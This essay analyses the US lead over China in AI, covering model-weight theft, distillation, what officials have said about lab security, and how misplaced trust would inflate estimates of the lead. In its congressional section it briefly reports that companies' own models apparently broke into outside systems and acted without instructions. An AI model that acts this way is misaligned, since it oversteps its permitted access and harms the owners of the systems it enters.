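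Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers concerns about China by saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down. But Amodei also describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its place to an American competitor long before China caught up. Secure weights don't protect a company from a competitor that builds its own model. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

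Anthropic has committed to a much shorter wait than the one it wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors, though this period could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Safety and security researchers can use the model in the meantime (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would add only 84 days over six generations of models, and criticises the company for refusing to adopt the longer wait on its own. Over the same six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough to use up most or all of even a 17-month lead.

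Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. The company slowed down partly because it thought its security wasn't yet good enough, which points away from the view that secure weights buy time for caution. A commenter on the post suggests that Chinese companies have also begun to fall behind as distillation becomes harder, which has made American developers less worried that they will catch up. That would fit the view better, but it is a guess. In any case, Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

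Some American officials have argued for keeping the country's AI lead over China. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) reports both remarks, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Neither remark rules out a wait of two or three months, which is far shorter than a moratorium. But an official who wants the largest possible lead would treat better security as a way to get further ahead.

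Using the time to negotiate requires a willing rival. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips from China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Measures that lengthen the lead can thus make an agreement harder to reach, and a rival that can't inspect the leader's models may fear the worst about them. The two governments are still talking, though, and Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

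The contributor who devised the 17-month scenario also doubts that a leading project would use the time well if it worked in secret. It might try to seize enormous power instead of sharing it. The contributor expects restraint mainly if the public learns about such projects almost as they happen, because the pressure to negotiate would then be very strong. People who fear a seizure of power more than an accident could therefore see a long, secure lead as the danger, and several competing projects might be safer than one that nobody can catch.

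## What officials believe about the lead and about lab security

A third view is that officials may race simply because they think the lead is small. On this view, a government only a few months ahead would hurry whether or not it trusted the labs, so trust in lab security explains little of race policy. It is easy to show that American officials describe the lead as small, but much harder to find out what they think of lab security, because they rarely say how well they think companies guard their model weights.

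### A lead of three to six months

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", estimated that the United States led China by three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He thought R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out some four months earlier, and said that China was catching up very fast. He gave the same range that summer in an interview for Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He also warned there that "we could hobble ourselves with excessive regulation", then called China a formidable competitor with roughly half the world's AI researchers.

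In January Sacks also complained that American companies had become "a little bit complacent" because they hadn't realised how close the Chinese were. He meant complacency about competitors, not hackers. In his account, companies got distracted because they thought they were far ahead, and DeepSeek would make them compete harder. This conflicts with the last step of the false-confidence chain, in which officials race because they overestimate the lead.

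Sacks cared about more than how many months ahead American models were. He said that Nvidia was about two years ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei in chips, and that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent. He also defined victory by market share, saying the United States would have won if, in five years, about 80 per cent of the world used American technology. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to worry about stolen weights, because stealing them doesn't give China the ability to make better chips, although a Chinese company that sold a stolen model cheaply could still take customers.

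Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, similarly told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*. In response, he proposed exporting American chips, algorithms and applications together as a package.

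Under the inequality d(1 − q)G > c, a small lead could outweigh doubts about security. Racing does more to raise a country's chance of coming first when the race is close, so d is larger. The table uses the earlier figures of 100 for the prize and 12 for the cost to show how much racing must raise that chance to be worthwhile.

| Believed chance of theft (q) | Racing pays if it raises the chance of being first by more than |
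|---|---|
| 10% | 13 percentage points |
| 30% | 17 points |
| 50% | 24 points |
| 70% | 40 points |
| 90% | No possible increase is enough |

If officials think the race is so close that hurrying would add 30 points, they will race even if they put the chance of theft at 50 per cent, and trusting the labs more wouldn't change their decision. If they think hurrying would add only 20 points, as in the earlier example, trust matters again. The third view is therefore most convincing for officials who think the race is very close and don't think theft is almost certain.

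### The lead that critics attribute to officials

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to stay ahead. Its supporters hold that an extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a durable lead, rules seriously slow innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that gaps between American and Chinese systems close within months.

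Abiri identifies what would have to be true for the policy to work, but officials may not believe it. Sacks described China as three to six months behind and catching up, so he was hardly counting on a durable lead in models. He could still have wanted light regulation because he feared falling behind, or because he expected the lasting advantage to come from chips and market share. Abiri's criticism applies better to officials who hope for a permanent lead than to those who are trying not to lose the race.

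The article also contains a counterexample to the idea that officials oppose regulation because they feel safe from theft. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in the same speech he said that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Vance may not have been thinking of model weights, but he opposed heavy regulation while worrying about stolen AI. Abiri attributes such policies to companies wanting freedom and politicians wanting a simple story, and neither motive depends on what anyone thinks of lab security.

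*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes officials from both parties who justify speed by citing the danger of falling behind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson reply that the race has no finish line and that the leader's progress helps the rival catch up. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but releasing the model showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later.

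Espionage makes this worse, in their view. Models in private companies' data centres are easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified facilities, and the companies' security is often too weak to stop state hackers, especially when the companies are hurrying. In this argument, racing weakens security, whereas in the false-confidence chain a mistaken belief about security encourages racing. Both could be true, and together they would be worse than either alone, because officials would push companies to move faster while that speed made theft easier.

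Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades, as has the West in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, because both technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. They think chips, data centres and electricity are the most likely route to a lasting lead in AI. This is close to Sacks's view that the American lead is larger in the hardware beneath AI models than in the models themselves. They and Sacks disagree mainly over whether a short lead in models justifies lighter rules.

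Neither article claims that officials trust the labs. The articles' criticism would apply equally to officials who had never thought about stolen weights. For planning purposes, such officials resemble falsely confident ones, since both count on months of lead that a theft could erase. A single briefing might change the minds of officials who had overlooked the risk, but those who believed the companies' assurances would need evidence that the assurances were wrong.

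### The White House on stolen AI

The Trump administration set out its race policy in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. They wrote that the country must stop its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and that this would take constant vigilance, according to the text Chiang reproduces on a personal website. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*, lists preventing such misuse and theft as one of three priorities behind the plan. Sacks was also warning about excessive regulation that summer.

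The plan has much more on removing rules than on protecting developers. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the passage on protecting AI innovations contains one recommendation. It calls for the defence and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to work with leading developers to guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. It includes no security standard or deadline.

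The White House was far more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence work. It wanted them to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5, and called for new technical standards to achieve this. The stated reason for the stricter demand is that these centres will handle some of the government's most sensitive data, so the difference does not necessarily mean that officials thought commercial labs were already secure enough. An administration that dislikes regulation might also leave commercial security to the companies even if it thought their security was poor.

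The same plan encourages developers to publish model weights but leaves the decision to them. The White House argued that open American models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". Officials who reason this way don't think the country's position depends entirely on keeping weights secret. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, which the leading American companies mostly keep closed.

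In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Kratsios raised theft again, this time by distillation. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American breakthroughs. He said the administration would share information about such campaigns with companies, develop defences with them and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

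In the memo, Kratsios also wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. An official who accepts this will think the true lead is larger than it appears from benchmark scores. That may be correct for distillation but misleading about weight theft, because a stolen copy performs exactly as well as the original.

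Public discussion often confuses extracting a model's capabilities with stealing its weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said the memo was about foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. The Associated Press, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), more accurately described an effort to extract capabilities from American systems, which doesn't require a break-in. Counting every official remark about "stolen" AI as doubt about weight security would therefore greatly overstate the doubt officials have expressed.

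Officials can worry about distillation and still trust companies to protect their weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending its Claude model 16 million queries through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such campaigns don't show that the weights are secure. Distillation is inexpensive and carries little risk, the companies doing it may have no access to what Chinese intelligence steals, and a spy agency with a stolen model would want to keep the theft secret. An official could still plausibly become more confident in the labs' security, reasoning that nobody would go to that trouble if they could copy the weights. Nothing in Kratsios's quoted remarks suggests that he reasoned this way.

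In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, also requires that the systems these agencies adopt be reliable and controllable. The order fits the third view well because it combines acceleration with concern about theft. It doesn't rule out false confidence, since the White House may still have worried most about theft by distillation.

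### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked about model weights more directly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by May 2025, two months before the Action Plan, the House Judiciary Committee was studying ways to stop the theft of AI data, including model weights.

At a hearing on 16 April 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked witnesses whether distillation was the greatest threat. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, pointed to the theft of model weights instead. "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights", he said, if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them. The two other witnesses whose answers appear in House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*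 (2026) put more emphasis on distillation and on Chinese access to American computing power. The answers are compatible, since distillation and chips may explain China's progress so far while weight theft remains the larger danger. Mahmood was a witness, not an official, but the members who heard his testimony were aware of the problem from then on.

Two weeks later Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, both Republicans, wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked the clearest question about lab security of any of these officials, which was whether each company currently believed it could "robustly secure model weights" and other sensitive information from Chinese attackers, whom they expected to be highly motivated. If not,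 the senators wanted to know what it would take. They also asked how many people had access to the weights, how many of them were Chinese nationals, and whether the company would notify the government of a theft.

Grassley and Banks had clearly thought about weight theft and did not take good security for granted, but their question does not show how much they trusted the companies. A senator might ask it to expose companies he strongly doubted, or to get written reassurance from companies he largely trusted. The letter is friendly. It calls the companies' work to advance American leadership essential, and Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators wanted to work with them. Doubts about security had not made either senator less keen to win the AI race.

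Other members of Congress distinguished the theft of model weights from less serious security failures. After unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model through another company's systems, Rep. Latta's *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* noted that this was not theft of the weights, but predicted that China would "almost certainly try to obtain, copy, or steal comparable systems". An official could believe that China will try this and still expect it to fail.

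OpenAI and Anthropic did answer a different congressional request that summer. On 10 August, dozens of members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked them about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither was open enough for Casar, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In those lapses, the companies' own models had apparently broken into outside systems. Full answers would have shown how well the companies controlled their models, which is separate from how well they protect the weights from spies.

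The same kind of incident prompted Sen. Jim Banks to write to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August. He asked how well companies protect models they have not disclosed, and how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). These models matter for any estimate of the lead because a company's best model may be one that only its staff have seen. Sacks compared models that the public could use, so a thief who took a better, unreleased model could gain more than his comparison suggests.

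Banks also asked how a new oversight body might deal with undisclosed models, and suggested discussing risks with China wherever a policy would be worth having even if China cheated. He doubts lab security and wants more oversight, as the false-confidence chain predicts. But he was reacting to models that had acted without instructions, so his interest in oversight may have little to do with the risk of theft.

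By 1 October Khanna had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for everything they knew about hostile attempts to obtain their weights, and about their defences. According to CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, he warned that a theft could instantly weaken America's technological lead, and said that national security and the economy had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. Khanna was not taking the security of weights for granted, and none of the other officials tied it so explicitly to the lead.

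The chairmen of two House committees were more concerned about Chinese models that anyone can download. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced their joint report of 20 November. The report deals mainly with American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use these models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind, at least in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build cyberattacks about as well as an American model from five months earlier. That gap is still close to six months, so the example is better evidence that such a lead is unsafe than that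 it has disappeared.

The chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and they use "stolen intelligence" mainly to mean distillation. The report's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models. In both cases, Republicans responded to Chinese gains by calling for more American development, as expected under the third view.

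Some Democrats also worried that restrictions could make the country lose its lead. In August Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) said that when the administration suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, the share price of a blacklisted Chinese lab roughly doubled. The letter warned that customers may turn to Chinese models if they see American ones as unreliable. Officials who share this worry may hesitate to impose strict controls even if they know the models need better protection.

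### Agencies and former officials

The agencies that know most about foreign hacking have said little in public about model weights. The joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA in September 2026 was about distillation. CAISI, which the Action Plan asked to help protect developers, had no permanent leader in August, according to House Select Committee Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The vacancy may slow that help, but it isn't evidence of what the staff think of lab security. Some of the relevant judgements are probably secret, since the House committees received classified briefings for their November report, which has a classified annex.

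Former officials speak more freely than serving ones. On 21 July 2026, several told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's main spy agency would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said counterintelligence now had to cover a wider range of targets, especially private companies.

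McMaster attributed the lag to a shift in priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies. His explanation did not involve trust in the labs. Defense One adds that the White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it has for quantum technology. Possible reasons include trust in the companies, a shortage of staff, and disagreement over who should be in charge.

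Former officials' statements are also limited evidence of what current officials believe. McMaster left the White House in 2018, and Buchanan served a different president and used the hearing to criticise Trump's policy on chip exports. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told reporters in April that the country would have to be very careful about sharing AI technology with partners, but he was discussing distillation.

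### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

Officials choose their public statements partly for effect. Sacks's estimate of the lead may be sincere, but it also supports his case for light regulation, since rules would seem less risky if the lead were two years. A member of Congress who writes a stern letter about Chinese spies gets publicity with little risk of offending voters. Public statements may therefore understate how large officials privately think the lead is and overstate their doubts about security.

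Officials also have reasons not to voice doubts about lab security, so their silence is poor evidence that they trust it. An official who thought that Chinese hackers could easily steal a company's model weights might keep quiet to avoid advertising the weakness, embarrassing the company or revealing what American intelligence knows.

Suppose that 90 per cent of legislators who doubt lab security would sign a letter asking companies about it, and that 60 per cent of those who trust the labs would also sign because the letter is popular and easy to sign. A signature should then raise an observer's estimate of the probability that a legislator doubts lab security from, say, 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. Sceptical letters also come from the few legislators who care most about the subject, so they provide almost no evidence of what the hundreds of members who never wrote one believe.

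Officials' actions don't clearly show whether they trust the labs, even if actions seem more reliable than warnings because protecting weights costs money. The Action Plan's modest help for commercial developers could mean that officials trust the labs, that they doubt the labs but think security is the companies' job, or that they fear strict rules would slow the companies down.

Some officials, such as Vance and the signatories of the Action Plan, clearly worry about theft and still support speed. This counts against the simplest version of the false-confidence claim, in which officials race because theft doesn't worry them. A defender of the claim could reply that these officials worry about distillation and general espionage but trust companies to keep the weights safe. Their public remarks aren't enough to tell whether this is right. Someone would have to ask them privately how likely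 they think it is that China could copy the best American model within a year, and whether they would support a different policy if they thought it more or less likely.

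## How far false confidence inflates an estimate of the lead

Nobody has measured how much officials trust lab security, but it is still possible to calculate how far a given amount of misplaced trust would distort their estimate of the lead. Let L be the lead in months if there is no theft, R the residual lead after a theft, and p the chance that a rival steals the weights. On average, the lead is then

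(1 − p)L + pR

An official who puts the chance of theft at b instead of p expects (1 − b)L + bR. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of months by which the official overrates the lead:

(p − b)(L − R)

The error in the estimated lead is the official's error about the chance of theft, multiplied by the number of months a theft would take off the lead. The table shows two cases in which the real chance of theft is 50 per cent and the official believes it is 10 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative. The long-lead case takes its figures, 17 months without a theft and 5 with one, from the scenario in which secure weights allowed time for caution. Correcting them to 22 and 10 would not change the error, because a theft would still shorten the lead by 12 months.

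| | Long lead | Short lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead without theft (L) | 17 months | 6 months |
| Residual lead (R) | 5 months | 2 months |
| Average lead the official expects | 15.8 months | 5.6 months |
| Actual average lead | 11 months | 4 months |
| **Error** | **4.8 months** | **1.6 months** |

False confidence inflates the estimate most in absolute terms when the true lead is long, because a theft can then erase more months. The two errors are similar as a share of the actual average, at 44 and 40 per cent.

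A long lead also gives the rival more time to steal. If the chance of theft is 4 per cent a month, it is 50 per cent over 17 months and 22 per cent over six. Using the 22 per cent figure for the short lead, and scaling down the official's belief in the same way from 10 per cent to about 4, cuts the error from 1.6 months to 0.7. This estimate is rough because a theft near the end of either period would set the leader back less than one at the start.

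For some plans, the chance of losing the lead matters more than its average length. Suppose a government with the long lead wants to spend 12 months negotiating. It has enough time unless somebody steals the weights, which would leave it with far too little. The plan therefore has a 50 per cent chance of failing, but officials put that chance at only 10 per cent. A plan that needs four months would survive a theft, so false confidence would not harm it.

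### Estimates of the American lead

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models mostly fall between four and nine months. The most direct method is to give both countries' models the same tests and calculate how long ago American models reached the Chinese models' level. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on benchmarks from five domains and put it about eight months behind. CAISI combines the results into a single score, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

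Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking and found a smaller gap. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The choice of tests therefore changes the estimated lag by at least a month for the same Chinese model. The estimate applies to the day that model comes out, and the lag then grows until the next Chinese release if American developers keep improving. An official briefed just before a major Chinese release would hear a larger number than one briefed just after.

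Journalists and analysts give similar figures. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. The writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. These summaries may draw on the same few evaluations, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. Their figures are somewhat higher than the three to six months Sacks gave in 2025.

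Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points in March on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

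Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how quickly the leader's score is rising. A six-point gap equals two months if the score rises by three points a month, but a year if it rises by half a point a month. Scores also bunch together when the best models can do nearly everything on a test, so a small difference may represent a long delay.

The gap may have started to widen again. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is compatible with the narrowing others measured earlier in the year.

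### A joint test of Kimi K3

Expressing the lead as a single number of months also hides large differences between tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The ExploitBench test gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far they got in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

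The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

An official could conclude from these results that Kimi K3 was 60 per cent as good as the leaders, one seventh as reliable as the best of them, or unable to carry out the most serious attacks at all. The institutes called the results preliminary and didn't translate them into a lead in months. Kimi K3's overall score rests on ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Irregular's separate test, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern.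 The model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solutions on a much harder set of problems.

The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. Customers, including anyone distilling the models, get versions with the safeguards on. A distiller would therefore collect few good examples of serious attacks, which may help explain Kimi K3's result of zero. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards, so theft could erase the lead in this kind of attack even if distillation had barely reduced it.

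### What a thief can do with fewer chips

How much of a lead survives a theft depends largely on the thief's chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei operates in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone with too little cooling for AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running.

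Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, allowing four months between sale and use. It estimates that the site has about 113,000 chips, with the combined power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, though the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31 across that range. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

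Other comparisons give different ratios because they count different things:

- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' production and find that Huawei's total is roughly 25 times smaller. Nvidia, however, sells to much of the world and not only to the United States.
- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, and expects a ratio of six or seven in 2027. Wang also gives a figure of about seven.

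The national ratio is lower partly because Chinese firms have smuggled chips and rented American ones in other countries. A spy agency might hesitate to run a stolen model on rented American hardware, where someone could notice it, so a thief's disadvantage may be larger than the national ratio.

A shortage of chips would hardly affect hacking. Each attempt at the simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost less than $500 at the price RAND gave in 2024. Even if a newer model costs 20 times as much to run, a state could easily afford thousands of attempts, so the residual lead in hacking would be close to zero.

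But using the model throughout an economy takes chips, and a country with a seventh as many can run roughly a seventh as many copies at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is in this widespread use, even if Chinese models become equally good. The commentary predicted that China would catch up in models during 2025, which the later evaluations don't support, but its argument about chips doesn't depend on that forecast. An official who thinks of the lead mainly as a lead in chips will therefore overestimate it very little by trusting the labs' security.

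Chips also limit how quickly a thief could build a successor. At a ratio of six, each step in the earlier scenario would take the rival 24 months instead of 20. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of export controls could raise the ratio to 12 in 2027, which would lengthen each step to 48 months. A more permissive policy could lower the ratio to three by 2030 and shorten each step to 12 months. The residual lead therefore depends partly on trade policy, and a government that relaxes chip controls because it feels far ahead also increases the damage a theft would do.

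For leads in the range that current estimates suggest, false confidence inflates the estimate by a few months at most. The table again uses a 50 per cent chance of theft, which officials believe to be 10 per cent.

| Lead without theft | Error if a theft removes the whole lead | Error if two months remain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
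| 9 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |

Mistakes about L itself can be just as large. If an official thought the lead was nine months when it was four, that mistake alone would inflate the estimate by 4.5 months, after discounting for a 10 per cent chance of theft. At present, then, misjudging Chinese models could distort the estimate more than misjudging lab security.

### Losing the lead while the weights are safe

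A rival that can't steal a model may get something comparable in another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on whether developers should publish weights, models routes that include theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, foreign releases and the rival's own research. The rival waits until the first route succeeds. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, called its rate. A route's average waiting time is then one divided by its rate, and the rates of independent routes add up.

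A rival's other routes to catching up limit the effect of false confidence because they reduce how much theft can shorten the lead. Suppose that the rival's own research would take 12 months on average, and so would theft. If these are the only two routes, the rival waits an average of 12 months if the weights are secure and six if they aren't. If distillation is a third route, also averaging 12 months, the rival waits six months if the weights are secure and four if they aren't. Theft then shortens the lead by two months instead of six.

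| Routes open to the rival | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Own research | 12 months |
| Own research, theft | 6 months |
| Own research, distillation | 6 months |
| Own research, distillation, theft | 4 months |

Curbing distillation would therefore make false confidence in lab security more harmful. The lead would be longer, so a theft would take away more of it, and a rival that had lost its cheapest way to catch up would have more reason to try stealing the weights.

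The assumptions are crude. A constant chance of success suits theft better than research, in which a team gets closer to its goal each month. The routes also affect one another, since distilled answers can speed up a rival's own work. And Commey's rival needs a substitute that is "adequate" for a particular purpose; Kimi K3 might be adequate for attacking a small, badly defended company but not for breaking into an up-to-date browser.

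Published weights limit the lead more directly. Once anyone can download a model, no country with enough chips can be further behind than that model is. AISI's comparison implies that when the best open models came out, any such country was at most four to seven months behind in hacking. Securing closed models can't lengthen the lead beyond this limit, whoever published the open one.

### Unreleased models

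CAISI's estimate of eight months compares only models that the public can use. The true lead is longer if American companies hold back more progress than Chinese ones, and shorter if they hold back less. For example, if the public gap were six months, and American companies held back three months of progress while Chinese companies held back one, the true lead would be eight months. If the amounts held back were reversed, it would be four.

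An official who is too confident in lab security can still estimate the lead accurately if they also overlook unreleased American models. Suppose an official relies on a public gap of six months, a residual lead of two months and a 10 per cent chance of theft, and so expects an average lead of 5.6 months. If unreleased models make the true lead nine months without theft, and the real chance of theft is 50 per cent, the actual average is 5.5 months. The official's estimate is almost exactly right only because the two mistakes cancel out. Learning about the unreleased models without correcting the belief about theft would raise the estimate to 8.3 months and make it much less accurate.

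The mistakes can also add up. If China has hidden enough progress to reduce the true lead to three months, and a theft would cut it to one, the true expected lead is two months, while the official still expects 5.6 months. American intelligence agencies may know more about Chinese models than the public does, but outsiders can't tell whether their estimates account for hidden progress.

### Thefts that nobody has noticed

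The formula gives the average error across possible outcomes. Once a theft has happened, the lead is R, and an official who doesn't know about the theft overestimates it by (1 − b)(L − R). In the two original cases, the overestimate is 10.8 months for the long lead and 3.6 months for the short one, more than twice the average error.

The official's estimate then stays wrong until someone discovers the theft or the rival reveals what it has. There is no good public evidence on how long this would take for model weights, though what RAND's experts said about capable intruders suggests it could take years. A rival would have reason to wait, because revealing the stolen model would prompt the victim to improve its security, and the rival may want to steal the next one too. It could use the model secretly for intelligence work or research, or release improvements gradually so that they looked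 like its own progress. American officials might also attribute those improvements to distillation, which they already suspect.

Testing the rival's public models wouldn't solve this problem. Kimi K3 failed to run code on any of the 41 targets, which suggests that Moonshot didn't build it from a stolen copy of the best American model, but a Chinese agency could still have such a copy.

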